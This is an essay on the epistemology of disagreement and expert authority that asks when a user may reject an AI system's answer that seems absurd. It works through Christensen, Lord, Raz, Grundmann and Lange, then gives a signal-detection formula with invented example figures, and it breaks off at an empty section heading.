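Kelly's objection to the equal weight view, that it leaves out what the original evidence supports, also applies to Independence. Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and isn't meant to correct every other error. The two peers in Kelly's example may both end up at 50%, but the one who began at 80% can still be criticized for misjudging the original evidence.

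He also argues that everyone except the most extreme steadfaster has to set some reasoning aside. If two people split a $71.20 bill with a 20% tip and round each share up to the nearest dollar, it follows with certainty that each share is $43. If one diner gives that proof full weight, it outweighs his friend's answer of $45, and it would still do so if a crowd of brilliant calculators all said $45. Most steadfast philosophers agree that he should become less confident when his friend disagrees, but they can only get that result if he stops relying fully on the proof while he considers whether he has made a mistake. I think this is the best argument for something like Independence, because it starts from a verdict that both sides accept.

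It is harder to say how much the diner should set aside. If he sets aside only his conclusion, he can still argue that the share before rounding is $42.72, so $45 must be wrong, which begs the question almost as badly. Setting aside everything that supports the conclusion would leave him with no way to assess his friend at all. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. If the friend agrees that the share is $42.72 before rounding and still insists on $45, the diner may use that step, and he has good reason to suspect that something strange is going on.

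This suggestion is useful with an AI system because the user can ask it to show its steps. If it agrees with the user about the total and the number of people but still answers $450, the user can rely on those points without begging the question. If it gives a different total, the user knows to check the total.

Someone might also dispute nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says Elvis told him that almost everybody else is deluded. If people set aside every belief he disputes, they have hardly anything left to assess him with. If they also had to revise their beliefs whenever they lacked an independent reason to think themselves more reliable, he could make them doubt almost everything. Christensen proposes instead that people should revise their beliefs only to the extent that they have good independent reasons to think the other person is reliable. A user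 would have few such reasons for the man in the hat but may have very good ones for an AI system with a long record of tested answers, so the user can't treat the two alike just because both have said something bizarre.

Christensen later tried to state the principle more exactly. In one of his examples, Alicia infers a claim about some birthdays from two reliable reports and is 99% confident in it. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug that makes people reach wrong conclusions in puzzles like this 30% of the time, while they feel clear-headed. Her inference was correct, but he thinks her confidence should still drop to about 70%. She has to treat herself like a measuring instrument and ask how likely a conclusion is to be true if someone in her condition has reached it.

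A second example applies this to two conclusions at once. Freny, a doctor, uses a blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins statistical reasoning but leaves simple reasoning alone. She should remain confident in ruling out the first disease but not the second, although both conclusions come from the same test.

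The user with the $450 answer is in much the same position. Evidence that the system is better at arithmetic gives them a reason to doubt their $43, but much less reason to doubt that they can tell which of two numbers is larger. How far they should trust that judgment depends on how often people like them are correct when they make the same comparison, and they nearly always are. People like them are likely to be correct much less often when the answer is about tax law and their understanding of the rules conflicts with the system's.

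Christensen doesn't claim that his account is complete. In his hardest realistic case, Isaac loathes his country's president and is sure that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may distort this judgment, but it may also distort his estimates of how distorted the judgment is and how far to trust people who disagree. Isaac should probably be less confident than his own estimate warrants, but Christensen can't say by how much, or where this self-doubt would stop. A user who strongly dislikes AI systems has the same problem when estimating how often they are right when they disagree with one.

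### Lord's counterexamples and Justin's repair

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence is false. Suppose you move into a flat where someone called Adams used to live, and her post keeps arriving. Priscilla, who sorts the post, believes that Adams still lives there. You know that she doesn't, because you live there with one roommate, who isn't Adams. That is obviously a good reason to dismiss Priscilla's opinion, but it's also the reason for your own belief, so Independence doesn't allow you to use it. Lord objects that Independence would let you say that you have more evidence than Priscilla, but not what the evidence is.

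The natural fix is to restrict the principle to people who share the same evidence. Lord replies with the example of a philosophy teacher whose student misreads a passage in an exam. They have the same text, but the teacher can dismiss the student's reading by pointing to the sentence that refutes it. Restricting the principle further, to peers, avoids this problem, but then the principle can't explain why the student shouldn't dismiss the teacher's reading just because it differs from their own. A large part of the reason for having the principle was to stop non-experts from dismissing experts this way.

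Lord mentions a version of this view that covers both peers and superiors, but objects that it still wouldn't explain what is wrong with being dogmatic towards people less reliable than oneself. That may be a serious gap in a general theory of disagreement, but it matters less to someone deciding how to treat an AI system more reliable than they are.

Lord also has a counterexample about peers, in which your roommate has all the same evidence as you and still thinks that Adams lives in the flat. Lord thinks the evidence is so strongly against the roommate's view that you can dismiss it without first considering whether he's on drugs, and that finding out he is sober wouldn't change this. Lord similarly argues that the common-sense check in the restaurant case was part of the diner's original reasoning, so the diner can't appeal to having made it without appealing to that reasoning.

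I think Lord is right that most people would reason in this direct way, and that it's hard to separate the check from the diner's reasons for rejecting $450. But suppose the user asks the AI system whether it has compared $450 with the total, and it replies that it has and that the answer is correct. If this is like learning that the roommate is sober, the user can dismiss the answer as before. On Christensen's account, the user has lost one explanation of the disagreement and should consider the others, including a second slip they haven't noticed. Christensen's advice seems better to me here, partly because looking for the slip takes little time.

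The paper, which Lord calls an obituary, rejects only the attempt to derive conciliation from Independence. Lord says that conciliationism might survive on some other basis.

Justin defends a narrower version of Independence, which requires people to set aside only the reasoning that evidence of their own unreliability calls into question. In his example, Rory has just read a magazine article about the Black Death when her colleague Max announces that it never happened. Because they are peers on common historical knowledge, Rory can't dismiss Max's view on the grounds that everyone learns about the Black Death at school. But she can appeal to the article, which goes beyond what they both know. Justin argues that this version answers Lord, because it lets people use some of their original evidence directly and doesn't force them to wonder whether the other person is joking.

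The narrower version still rules out the dogmatic replies. Justin gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, until her co-pilot points out that they are flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without any feeling of confusion. Hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. She can't dismiss the warning by citing her confidence in the calculation, because the warning is about that calculation.

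It seems odd, though, that Rory's right to dismiss Max should depend on a magazine article. If she had learned about the Black Death only at school, she would presumably be just as entitled to think Max was wrong, and she would need something like Christensen's list of strange explanations to justify dismissing him. Justin acknowledges a related problem, that Max might have read the same article, and leaves it to be solved in a fuller account.

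That problem is worse with an AI system, because its training data may well include any article the user has read on the subject. The user's additional evidence is more likely to be something the system hasn't received, such as a second page of the bill that the user forgot to photograph.

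## The view that an expert's verdict cannot be rejected for seeming absurd

An AI system may already have considered everything a user knows about a question. If it has, and if it is also better at weighing that knowledge, it is hard to see what the user gains by weighing it again. Some philosophers conclude that a recognised expert's verdict replaces a layperson's own reasons, which then no longer count for or against it. They call this preemption, and it makes absurd-looking answers much harder to dismiss.

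The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was thinking about orders and laws. *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) recounts Raz's example of a soldier who receives an order he thinks is mistaken. Raz thinks the soldier takes the order as a reason not to act on his own view of the merits, rather than as one more consideration, perhaps a heavy one, to add to the rest. The soldier may keep his view, and it may even be correct. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains Raz's comparison of an authority with a court. The parties put their reasons to the judge, and once the judge has ruled, the verdict replaces those reasons.

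In her 2012 book on epistemic authority, Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates the view with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver is in a hurry and would hate to get a ticket, but if he accepts the authority of the law, he stops without weighing either consideration, even though he remembers both. On this view, someone who believes an expert on authority likewise still has their own reasons and can recite them, but mustn't weigh them against what the expert said.

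A law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a new reason to do so. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that an expert cannot create a reason for belief in this way. If the expert had no good reason for her claim, she gives her listeners a misleading reason to believe it, however much they trust her. The same would be true of an AI system that invents a court case. A user who trusts the system may be reasonable to believe the case exists, but the only basis for that belief is the invention.

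### The argument from track records

Raz's best-known argument for preemption compares error rates. Suppose you know that someone is right more often than you are on some range of questions, but you still make up your own mind first and then give their verdict some extra weight. You make mistakes as often as they do when you end up agreeing with them, but when you still contradict them, you make mistakes as often as you did before, which is more often than they do. So you would do better never to contradict them.

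In the earlier example of 100 questions, the AI system gets 90 right and the person gets 80, and on 18 questions only one of them is right. If the person overrules the system on half of those 18, and is no better than chance at picking the ones it got wrong, he can expect to get 85 right, compared with 90 if he always defers.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about three quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. Lackey rejects preemption but gives a more lifelike example. If someone knows they are bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it, they may do worse by weighing the colleague's opinion against their own than by accepting it, since the same prejudice can distort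 the weighing.

Raz's argument, however, applies only when no other relevant information is available. Suppose the person overrules the system on only five questions, and on four of those he alone is right. He then scores 93, which beats both his own record and the system's. Likewise, if a faint click came before every red flash, a rat that always predicted green would do worse than one that listened for the click. People should therefore ignore apparent absurdity if it picks out the system's mistakes no better than chance, but the scores alone can't show whether it does.

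### Grundmann's argument

Grundmann prefers an argument that doesn't rest on scores. He imagines Sara, a pupil who hears that according to Einstein it isn't true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was much better than she is at judging what it shows about physics. Sara can see that if she lets her experience count alongside his verdict, she will end up somewhere other than where he did, after he had already considered that experience. The general argument goes like this:

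1. If a layperson weighs their own evidence from the expert's field together with the expert's verdict, their judgment will differ from the expert's.
2. A judgment that differs from the expert's for this reason is most likely irrational.
3. So a layperson who weighs their own evidence in this way will most likely judge irrationally.

The first premise is easiest to accept for degrees of confidence. If Einstein is 99% sure and Sara gives her own experience even a little weight, she might end up at 97%. The second premise is based on how she could have reached 97%. She may have double-counted evidence already included in his verdict, used evidence that he knows to be false or irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

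Grundmann attaches three conditions to the second premise. The layperson must have no reason to think that (1) they have evidence from the field that the expert lacks, (2) the expert's verdict depends on considerations from outside the field, or (3) equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A diner who forgot to photograph the second page of the bill fails the first condition once he finds the page in his hand, so he can use what is on it.

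The weak point of Grundmann's argument is the phrase "most likely". Experts usually weigh the evidence well, but they also misread numbers and drop minus signs, and when they do, rejecting their verdict need not be irrational. Grundmann's second premise is very plausible for an expert's verdicts in general, but the argument covers absurd-looking verdicts only if the premise is still plausible for them.

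### The pastor, the pills and the red light

Lackey objects that preemption gives people no way to reject outrageous testimony. Suppose she regards the pastor of her church as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has much evidence to the contrary, but if his word replaces that evidence, it is rational for her to believe him. She also thinks Zagzebski's account makes the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational. Zagzebski lets people treat a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that its beliefs will survive their own reflection, and someone raised in such a group reflects using beliefs the group gave them. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose word people weigh with everything else they know.

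Zagzebski anticipated part of this objection. In her example, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. She thinks the patient can refuse, because people trust authorities for reasons and can withdraw that trust when an authority says something outrageous. She chose 4,000 rather than 40,000 so that the advice would be outrageous but still physically possible to follow.

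The number is still too high for that purpose. At a quarter of a gram each, 4,000 pills an hour comes to 24 kilograms a day, and people without medical training can see that this won't work. A better example would be 400 pills a day, which a patient could swallow with effort.

Grundmann thinks that Zagzebski's reply fails even if the number is right. The patient's grounds for calling the prescription outrageous are presumably beliefs about medicine, which the physician's verdict was supposed to replace. Grundmann compares them with the look of objects under coloured light. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. Their looking red then gives him no reason to think that they are red. However intensely red they look, he can't conclude that his colleague is wrong about the lamp, even if 20 other people come in and see red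 too. To trust his eyes again, he would need information from elsewhere, for instance that the colleague had lied.

Philosophers say that the colleague has undercut Fred's evidence rather than outweighed it. Outweighed evidence still counts and may prevail when combined with further evidence, whereas undercut evidence has no weight to add. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann base their whole defence of preemption on undercutting. Lackey wonders how a verdict could seem crazy to someone once it has replaced their reasons. Grundmann answers that the reasons remain in the person's mind and keep producing the impression, just as the widgets keep looking red.

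The comparison works better for some verdicts than for others. A red lamp makes white widgets look red, so Fred should expect the widgets to look red if his colleague is right. Similarly, relativity is about speeds and distances that nobody meets in ordinary life, so Sara should expect some of it to sound absurd even if it is true. But nobody expects a correct share of a restaurant bill to look larger than the whole bill, so the diner's impression that $450 is too large is more to be expected if her friend has made a slip than if the friend is right.

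Grundmann considers the suggestion that outrageous claims might reliably indicate an expert's slips. He replies that Fred's colleague could also be confused or joking, and that Fred can't tell this from how intense the red looks. That is true because the lamp would explain the red equally well. It doesn't follow that a claim's seeming false can never be a sign of error when the expert's being right wouldn't explain why it seems false.

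Grundmann concedes that undercutting comes in degrees. If someone has only weak evidence that a source is an expert, perhaps at second or third hand, the source's verdicts only partly cancel that person's own reasons, so they may reject an outrageous verdict simply because it is outrageous. Grundmann suspects that people usually have strong enough evidence of expertise. However, someone who knows about an AI system's accuracy mainly from the company that sells it may not.

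### Reasons from outside the expert's field

Grundmann rejects Zagzebski's reply but agrees that laypeople can often dismiss outrageous verdicts. An expert's verdict cancels only the layperson's reasons from the expert's own field, so the layperson can still use reasons from outside it. Grundmann calls these reasons domain-independent and finds three main sources of them.

One ground for rejecting an expert's verdict is what other people think. If most experts reject a colleague's claim, a layperson can reject it too without knowing anything about the subject. Agreement among laypeople can also be enough. Grundmann imagines 1,000 of them who each do a calculation independently, are each right slightly more than half the time, and all get the same answer. Together they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, as few as 55 laypeople who all agree could just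 outweigh the expert if each is right 51% of the time.

Logic and the meanings of words are another source of grounds for rejecting an expert's claim. A reader who knows no biology can reject a biologist's theory if it contradicts itself, unless the biologist is also the better logician. The last source is other sciences, because a claim in one field often has consequences in another.

The forecast that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland shows how a layperson can combine different grounds for doubting an expert. The layperson may not argue from their own ideas about meteorology. They can say that rain is by definition liquid, but this only helps if the forecaster meant the word literally, since potatoes could in principle fall from a cloud after a tornado. Physics gives them a stronger objection, because a tornado is very unlikely to pick up only potatoes, and unlikely to pick up any,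 since they grow underground. Grundmann reports Steffen Koch's objection that a first-rate meteorologist probably also knows more physics than the layperson. Grundmann answers that the layperson can still rely on what physicists in general think about raining potatoes.

If a calculator shows 2+2=5, a person might say that nobody who understands the words could believe it. Grundmann is wary of this reply because philosophers disagree about whether understanding a concept ever requires holding a particular belief. He also thinks outside evidence can undermine mathematical insight. If neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that accompanies faulty proofs, and told you that you had shown it while writing yours, you should start to doubt the proof. But you also know from school and textbooks that mathematicians agree that 2+2 is 4. Because this is knowledge about mathematicians, you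 can use it to reject the calculator's answer even if the calculator is better than you at arithmetic.

In the restaurant case, Grundmann appeals to the principle that a part of a collection cannot be larger than the whole. The friend who says that each share is $450 most likely accepts this principle, so her beliefs conflict. The diner can point this out without relying on his own calculation. If she gave up the principle to keep her answer, he could cite the mathematicians again.

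This is the diner's common-sense check described differently, and the check may fall within the friend's field. If her field is mental arithmetic, it seems to include telling which of two numbers is larger. Grundmann's best defence is that he distinguishes fields by method. An astrophysicist predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson does, but once the comet is in the sky she is no better at seeing that it is there. Working out 20% of a bill and comparing two printed numbers are also different methods, and someone can be better at the first without being better at the second.

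Grundmann allows that laypeople sometimes have no domain-independent reasons for rejecting an outrageous verdict. In two of his eight examples of such verdicts, a layperson might have to believe something that is probably false. Patients in an isolated community with no access to medical research couldn't know that no other physician prescribes thousands of pills. Members of a similarly isolated church couldn't know that other moral authorities disagree with their pastor. He thinks it would be rational for them to believe what they are told, because rational belief is sometimes mistaken. The patient might want a second opinion before taking the pills, but Grundmann notes that this would apply to every risky treatment, including ones that seem normal.

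The case of the isolated patient is easier to accept than that of the churchgoer, because the patient may have seen the physician cure people. It is less clear what evidence the churchgoer could have that her pastor is good at moral judgment. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that people identify experts most easily when they have an independent way of telling who gets things right, and that they have none for morality. If the churchgoer's evidence of the pastor's expertise is that weak, his word cancels her reasons only partly, as Grundmann concedes, and she may be able to reject it.

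### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, which suggests a simpler exception. He illustrates the difference with a sum of about 30 numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though possibly by less than one. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the addition.

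Raz asks whether an authority's directives might fail to bind people when the directives are mistaken. If the exception covered great mistakes, people would have to redo the authority's reasoning every time to find out whether it had made one, and there would be little point in having the authority. An exception for clear mistakes would avoid this problem. Raz leaves open whether legitimate authority has such a limit, but the limit would fit his theory, since Perry notes that on Raz's account a directive may exclude only some of the reasons that bear on a decision.

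For sums, this exception seems better than Grundmann's. Checking for a missing fraction is arithmetic, so Grundmann would have to show that the check falls outside the calculator's field before anyone could use it. Raz's approach allows the check as long as it is quick and avoids the reasoning at which the calculator is better. The $450 share is a clear mistake as well as a great one, while a $45 share might be a mistake but wouldn't clearly be one.

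The exception helps less with the prescription for 400 pills a day. If the physician is wrong, the mistake is enormous, but a patient who knows no medicine has no quick way to detect it. They have only a feeling that the number is too high, and would need to ask another physician or find out what the pills contain.

The exception also can't apply whenever a person feels that they have spotted a clear mistake, because that feeling can be wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show problem about switching doors, most people think it's obvious that switching makes no difference, but they are wrong. People need a test that they rarely get wrong, which makes the exception very close to the common-sense check. Even the missing fraction might not be a mistake if, for example, there was an instruction to round the total.

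### Preemption by an AI system

In a 2025 paper, Rico Hauswald argued that AI systems can be epistemic authorities ("artificial epistemic authorities"). Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald starts from the fact that people already defer to some sources that have no beliefs or don't testify, and defines authority broadly enough to include AI. Mizrahi (2025) replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that large language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise, and argues against the conclusion that people are obliged to rely on accurate AI systems.

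Bell doubts that new definitions help much with practical questions, including whether an AI's output should replace a user's reasons or be added to them. He recommends reasoning about such a system as if it were a human informant, while keeping track of how it differs from one. This advice is useful for preemption, because different arguments for preemption depend on different similarities between the system and a human informant. Raz's argument requires only that the source be right more often than you are, which can be true of a thermometer. Grundmann's requires that the source has already taken your evidence into account. A thermometer may be more accurate than you, but its reading doesn't take account of the ice on the pond, so it isn't irrational to let the ice affect how far you trust the reading.

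An AI system falls somewhere between Einstein and the thermometer. It has the evidence its user put in the message, and it may have learned much of the user's general knowledge in training, but it doesn't know what the user saw and didn't mention. Mizrahi's point about accountability seems less important here, because it doesn't make the system's answers any less likely to be true. It bears on whether anyone could have a duty to believe an AI system, and Keren takes such a duty to distinguish authority from mere trustworthiness.

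Lange gives the fullest case against preemption by AI, the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's independent reasons. He grants that the view has some appeal because AI systems can be very accurate and don't get tired. But he thinks familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Even an excellent authority may have missed something the layperson knows, and because AI systems do so well overall, users may assume they have missed nothing. Systems that also decide what people see and read can entrench mistaken beliefs without anyone noticing. And a doctor who adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it gives up her own grounds without gaining new ones.

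The last complaint goes a little too far, because the system's record is a reason to believe the diagnosis, though the doctor doesn't understand why it is correct. Grundmann answers a similar worry by separating belief from understanding. A layperson can first accept the expert's verdict, then practise the relevant reasoning without relying on it. Once they regularly reach the same verdicts as the expert, they are an expert themselves. The doctor could do the same with old scans, which would also help with Lange's worry that doctors who simply defer will gradually lose their skills.

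Instead of preemption, Lange proposes that an AI's output should count as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He thinks users should defer unless one of his four grounds for withholding trust applies. Apparent absurdity isn't one of these grounds, and it doesn't obviously satisfy any of them. One strange answer isn't a recurring error, and the user can't count it as an error at all without first deciding that it is wrong. The user's own disagreement doesn't count either, because the user isn't a comparably reliable source. An absurd answer may suggest that the question was outside the tested area, but the user would have to confirm this by checking what the tests covered.

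The last exception is for reasons that the system didn't take into account. Suppose the diner's photograph shows the total clearly, and the system answers $450. The answer seems absurd to him because of the total, which the system also had. He can argue that the system probably never compared its answer with the total. If he has evidence that it did, none of the exceptions applies, and Lange's rule requires him to defer.

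This is surprising, because on Lange's definition the diner's knowledge of the total should still count, and it would presumably outweigh the system's answer. The rule seems closer to preemption than the definition is, and its exceptions are much like Grundmann's. Both philosophers allow exceptions for evidence that the source lacks, for questions outside its area and for disagreement among sources of similar quality. They disagree about whether the user's other reasons still count at all, but their instructions will usually lead a user to the same conclusion about a particular answer.

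Lange adds that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. He argues that a system needs accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to find out when an exception applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they have a narrow task, clinical validation and doctors who can question odd results. A general-purpose chatbot may be more accurate than its user and still not qualify, if the user can't tell which of its answers anyone has tested.

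### When one system is better at nearly everything

Grundmann's solution works because human experts specialise. A meteorologist probably isn't also the best available physicist, logician and mathematician, but a single AI system may be better than its user at all of these. If fields are something like school subjects, the user has very few domain-independent reasons left. Koch's objection about the meteorologist who also knows physics would then apply almost everywhere.

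Some of Grundmann's resources are still available to the user. Anyone who can read can look up what human experts think in a textbook. This works well for the claims about 2+2=5 and raining potatoes. It works less well for a new result that no human expert has studied, or in a field where the system has become more reliable than the experts. Asking other AI systems is quicker, but Grundmann's 1,000 laypeople outweighed the expert because they worked independently. Ten systems that learned from much the same text may share a mistake, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

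The user can also compare the answer with the system's other answers. In the restaurant case, Grundmann argued partly that the friend herself accepts that a part can't exceed the whole. Similarly, a user can open a new conversation and ask whether one person's equal share of a bill can ever be more than the bill. If the system answers no, its two answers conflict, and the user can notice this without being the better logician. The user still needs to check that both answers are about the same thing, since the first may have included something from a second slip.

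The comet example suggests a better way to understand "domain-independent" when the source is a general-purpose AI. Grundmann defines an expert relative to you as someone who judges more reliably than you by a certain method and with the relevant information. So a reason is independent if it comes from a method, or from information, that gives the AI no advantage over you. An AI could know more than you about every subject taught at university and be no better placed to know whether the plate in front of you is empty. Grundmann makes the same kind of exception for pain. If a physician concludes from brain scans that a patient isn't in pain, the patient can reject this, because the patient knows about the pain in a way the physician can't.

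The same idea explains how a system can be superior on hard sums but not on easy ones, as Grundmann suggests about the calculator. Suppose that an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 arithmetical tasks of any kind. Its user gets one in five long multiplications wrong, but misjudges which of two printed numbers is larger only once in a million. The system would score far higher than the user on a test that mixed the two tasks. If they disagree about a long multiplication and one of them is right, the odds are about 2,500 to one that the system is right, but if they disagree about which of two numbers is larger, the odds are 100 to one that the user is right.

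People can divide fields so finely that they can always justify rejecting an answer. Someone who has just rejected an answer about tax can say that the system may be better than them at tax law in general, but not at obvious tax questions, and that this was an obvious one. To prevent this, the user has to be able to recognise the easy questions before seeing the system's answer, and there has to be some record of how people like them do on such questions. A category like "comparing two printed numbers" meets both conditions, unlike "tax questions where the right answer is obvious to me", which meets neither.

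## How much a sense of absurdity shows about a reliable source

Even with a good record of how people do on a kind of question, a user needs a rule for applying it to one absurd-looking answer. Elga offers one, a refined version of the equal weight view that doesn't always give both sides equal weight. Suppose you and a friend are equally good judges of some matter, except that she can't think straight in hot weather and you can. Before considering the question, you think that if the two of you disagree on a hot day, there is an 80% chance that she will be the one who is wrong. If the day turns out hot and you do disagree, then on Elga's view you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

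Your confidence that you are right should equal your prior probability of being right, given what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. "Prior" means independent of your own reasoning about the question and of the other party's answer, not necessarily earlier in time. Someone who made up their mind about the Monty Hall puzzle years before they first used an AI system can still set that reasoning aside and ask whether they or the system would probably be right about such a puzzle.

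If two people get different answers to a multiplication, Elga counts several things among the circumstances of the disagreement, including how much scratch paper each had, how much coffee each drank, how sure each felt and how absurd each finds the other's answer. He excludes the detailed reasoning behind either answer. To judge how likely you were to be right given that reasoning, you would have to redo the multiplication, and the probability would no longer be prior to working through the problem.

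Because absurdity is one of the circumstances, the rule gives a sensible result when you and a friend work out a restaurant bill and you get $28 while she gets $280. Before the meal, you would have said that either of you was equally likely to be right in a disagreement, but probably also that if her answer ever struck you as insane, the mistake was much more likely to be hers. So you may favour your own answer, as long as you don't know how it looks to her. If you know that she finds $28 just as insane as you find $280, and that each of you had to back down about half the time when this happened in the past, Elga thinks you should consider the two answers equally likely.

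The rule also covers advisers who are better than you. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He would conclude the same about his future self if he learned that tomorrow he would believe the eggplant forecast.

Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out a limit on this kind of reply. In his version of the case, two people add up a column of whole numbers, and one gets 50 while the other gets 400*e*, where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Whole numbers can't add up to that, so the second person has clearly made a mistake. But in every disagreement you think the other person is mistaken, so if that were enough to disregard their answer, the equal weight view would never apply. You can disregard an answer only if it is so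 outrageous that you wouldn't defer to anybody who gave it.

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that Elga's rule amounts to the standard advice to update on new evidence, and that it is compatible with any prior opinion. A person can obey the rule by never budging if they expect to be right in every disagreement with someone, or by always giving in if they expect to be wrong. Elga's ban on detailed reasoning limits what counts as a circumstance, but it doesn't supply the probabilities, and Elga says he has no general account of how to judge the abilities of forecasters, dentists or gossipy neighbours. So to apply the rule to an AI system's answer that seems absurd, a user first needs some idea of how often such answers turn out to be wrong.

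### Turning the rule into a formula

A sense of absurdity can be treated as a detector that goes off for some of the system's answers. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) take this approach to people who have to notice inaccurate or unfair outputs, using signal detection theory, which describes how well a judge can separate a signal from noise. Reporting a signal that is there is a hit, and mistaking noise for a signal is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the false-alarm rate as the number of false alarms divided by the number of noise-only trials.

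Here the signal is a mistake by the AI system. The hit rate is the share of its wrong answers that look absurd to the user, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its right answers that do. The share of absurd-looking answers that are right depends on both rates and on how often the system makes mistakes, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% doesn't mean that only 0.5% of absurd-looking answers are right.

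An absurd-looking answer is either a wrong answer that set off the detector or a right one that did. The first happens with a frequency of the error rate times the hit rate, and the second with a frequency of the share of right answers times the false-alarm rate. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

**Odds that the AI is wrong = (error rate / (1 − error rate)) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)**

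All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the system gets 5% of questions wrong, and that 60% of its wrong answers and 0.5% of its right answers look absurd to the user. The odds that an absurd-looking answer is wrong are then 5/95 times 60/0.5, or about 6.3 to 1, which is an 86% chance. The table shows how this chance changes with other inputs, using the number of absurd-looking answers the user would see in 20,000 questions.

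| | Wrong and absurd-looking | Right and absurd-looking | Chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, system wrong on 5% | 600 | 95 | 86% |
| Counterintuitive questions, system wrong on 5% | 600 | 5,700 | 10% |
| One question in ten counterintuitive, system wrong on 5% | 600 | about 655 | 48% |
| Ordinary questions, system wrong on 0.5% | 60 | about 100 | 38% |
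| The same, with the silliest errors fixed first | 20 | about 100 | 17% |

On counterintuitive questions, the user finds 30% of the right answers absurd. The system is no more accurate on these questions than on others, and the user still spots 60% of its mistakes, but false alarms now outnumber correctly spotted mistakes by more than nine to one.

In the third row, the user faces a mix of ordinary and counterintuitive questions and can't tell them apart. Counterintuitive questions are only a tenth of the mix, but they raise the average false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 3.45% and produce about half of all the absurd-looking answers. The resulting 48% isn't accurate for either kind of question. A user who could sort the questions beforehand would know that an absurd-looking answer is probably wrong if the question is ordinary and probably right if it is counterintuitive.

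The formula multiplies odds, whereas people often think of conciliation as averaging two opinions. Wilson describes a case in which the result of averaging depends on the order of the steps. Two peers know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One thinks it 80% likely that the coin is biased, and the other thinks it 20% likely. They then see it land heads. If they average their opinions and then update on the toss, they end up at 67%, but if they update first and then average, they end up at 61%. Multiplying odds gives the same result in either order. A user who finds an answer absurd and then learns that a second system contradicts it ends up with the same odds as a user who learns of the contradiction first, provided that each weighs the second piece of evidence properly in light of the first.

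### The same reaction to a better system

The last two rows of the table describe a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes. If the user's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, an absurd-looking answer has only a 38% chance of being wrong. The chance falls because there are far fewer mistakes to spot, while the number of right answers that look absurd is almost the same.

The hit rate probably won't stay the same either. Developers and testers can find an absurd mistake more easily than a subtle one, so they may fix the absurd ones first. The original system made 1,000 mistakes in 20,000 answers, and 600 of them looked absurd. Suppose the improved system makes 100, and only 20 of them look absurd. The hit rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, and the chance that an absurd-looking answer is wrong is now 17%. A user who learned to trust this reaction on the old system would be wrong about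 five times in six if they trusted it on the new one.

An absurd-looking answer is more likely wrong than right only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds the odds that the AI is right. For a system that errs 5% of the time, those odds are 19 to 1, so the user in the first row, with a ratio of 120, meets this condition. For a system that errs 0.5% of the time, the odds are 199 to 1, so the same user does not meet it.

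Even if every wrong answer seems absurd to a user, an answer that seems absurd is probably wrong only if the share of right answers that seem absurd is below roughly the system's error rate. If a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and a user finds one right answer in 500 absurd, an answer that seems absurd to that user is still more likely to be right than wrong.

Meeting the condition isn't enough to justify dismissing an answer, because someone who dismisses it remains about as sure as before that it is false. If that requires a 95% chance that the answer is false, the ratio must be 19 times higher, or 361 for the first system and 3,781 for the second. With a hit rate of 60%, the user could then find at most about one in 600 of the first system's right answers absurd, and about one in 6,300 of the second's.

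A user can raise the ratio by being harder to shock. If a system errs 5% of the time, someone who finds 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones absurd has a ratio of 9, and an answer that looks absurd to them has about a 32% chance of being wrong. Someone who finds 20% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones absurd has a ratio of 100, which raises the chance to about 84%. The second person misses four mistakes in five but has much better reason to take the reaction seriously.

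Simple disagreement is a far weaker signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled data in which people who disagreed with an AI kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and about 66% of the time when it was right, a ratio of about 1.2.

### Hard questions and the user's own answer

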